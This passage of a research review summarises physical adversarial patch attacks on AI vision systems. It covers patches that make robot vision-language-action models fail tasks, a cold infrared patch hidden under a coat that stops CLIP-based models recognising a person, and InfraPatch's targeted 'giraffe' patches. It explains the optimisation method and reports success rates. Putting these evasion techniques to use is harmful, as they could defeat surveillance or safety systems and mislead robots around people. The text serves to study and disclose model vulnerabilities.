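Lu and colleagues label the last column of results "physical", but the label seems to refer to the training data rather than to a printed patch. They also tried the attack on a real robot, in a few trials of three tasks, and the robot failed every time. This shows that the attack can work outside simulation, but there were too few trials to estimate how often.

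Longer exposure helps an attacker who targets a robot, whereas it makes hiding a traffic sign harder. In Horiba and colleagues' simulations, the SmolVLA model completed 41.4% of its tasks without a patch, 18.6% when the patch appeared three times and 6.2% when it appeared ten times. The success rate of π0.5 also fell with each increase, though less steeply. A wrong movement changes the robot's position, so the robot may still have to recover from earlier errors after the patch disappears.

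### Patches that only an infrared camera can see

Infrared cameras record heat, so a patch can be hidden from people and still affect the model. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attached a cold patch to a person's inner clothing and covered it with a coat. Passers-by would see only the coat, while the infrared camera recorded a dark grid of curved lines.

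They designed the patch for vision-language models that classify infrared images, describe them or answer questions about them. The attack is universal but untargeted. It starts from pictures that the model correctly recognises as people, finds the main ways in which their features vary, and looks for a patch that moves the features outside that range:

$$r = \|(I - UU^\top)(z' - \mu)\|^2$$

*z*′ is the list of features for a patched picture, μ is the average for clean pictures of people, and the columns of *U* are the main directions in which clean pictures normally vary. Suppose there are only two features, and clean pictures vary only in the first. If a patch moves a picture 3 units in the first and 4 in the second, *r* is 4² = 16, because only the second movement takes the picture outside the normal range.

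The attacker needs access to the model's features but not its gradients. An evolutionary search tries many grids, keeps the better ones and varies them. It simulates folds in the clothing and changes of view so that the pattern is more likely to work on a moving person.

In digital tests on 300 artificial infrared versions of ordinary photographs, the patch made OpenAI's CLIP give an answer other than "person" 94.33% of the time. Three other versions of CLIP, each tested with its own patch, did so 34.33% to 61.67% of the time. The patch made for OpenAI's version succeeded against those three only 14% to 51% of the time.

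Hu and colleagues then filmed a person wearing the patch. It succeeded in 70.76% of frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11 metres, and in 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. They took three frames per second from only 80 to 90 seconds of video per scene, so the frames are far from independent. They also counted any answer other than "person" as a success, including mistakes the model would have made without the patch.

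The coat largely removes the trade-off between strength and disguise, because its pattern doesn't have to look natural to people at the scene. Someone watching the infrared video could still see the pattern. An ordinary camera beside the infrared one would still show a person, but a second sensor isn't a complete defence. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which Wei and colleagues made one physical patch that attacks visible and infrared detectors together.

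*InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a targeted attack on ten infrared models. Its grey patches cover about 5% of the picture and are optimised to make a model see a giraffe. Depending on the task, this means classifying the picture as a giraffe, mentioning one in a description, or answering "yes" when asked whether there is one. The success rate ranged from 86% to 100%, while unoptimised grey patches of the same size never produced the target response in tests on three of the models.

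These patches differ greatly from the printed toaster sticker. The researchers made a new one for each picture, with full access to the model, and tested them only digitally, on artificial infrared images. They state that their results don't show that the patches are universal or can be used physically. The ten models also derive from open models released between 2021 and 2024, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

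"Giraffe" may also be an easy target, and it is the only one *InfraPatch* tested. A network of dark lines looks something like a giraffe's coat. The curved grid in the other infrared study wasn't designed to produce any particular label, but CLIP classified several people in that study's published examples as giraffes or zebras.
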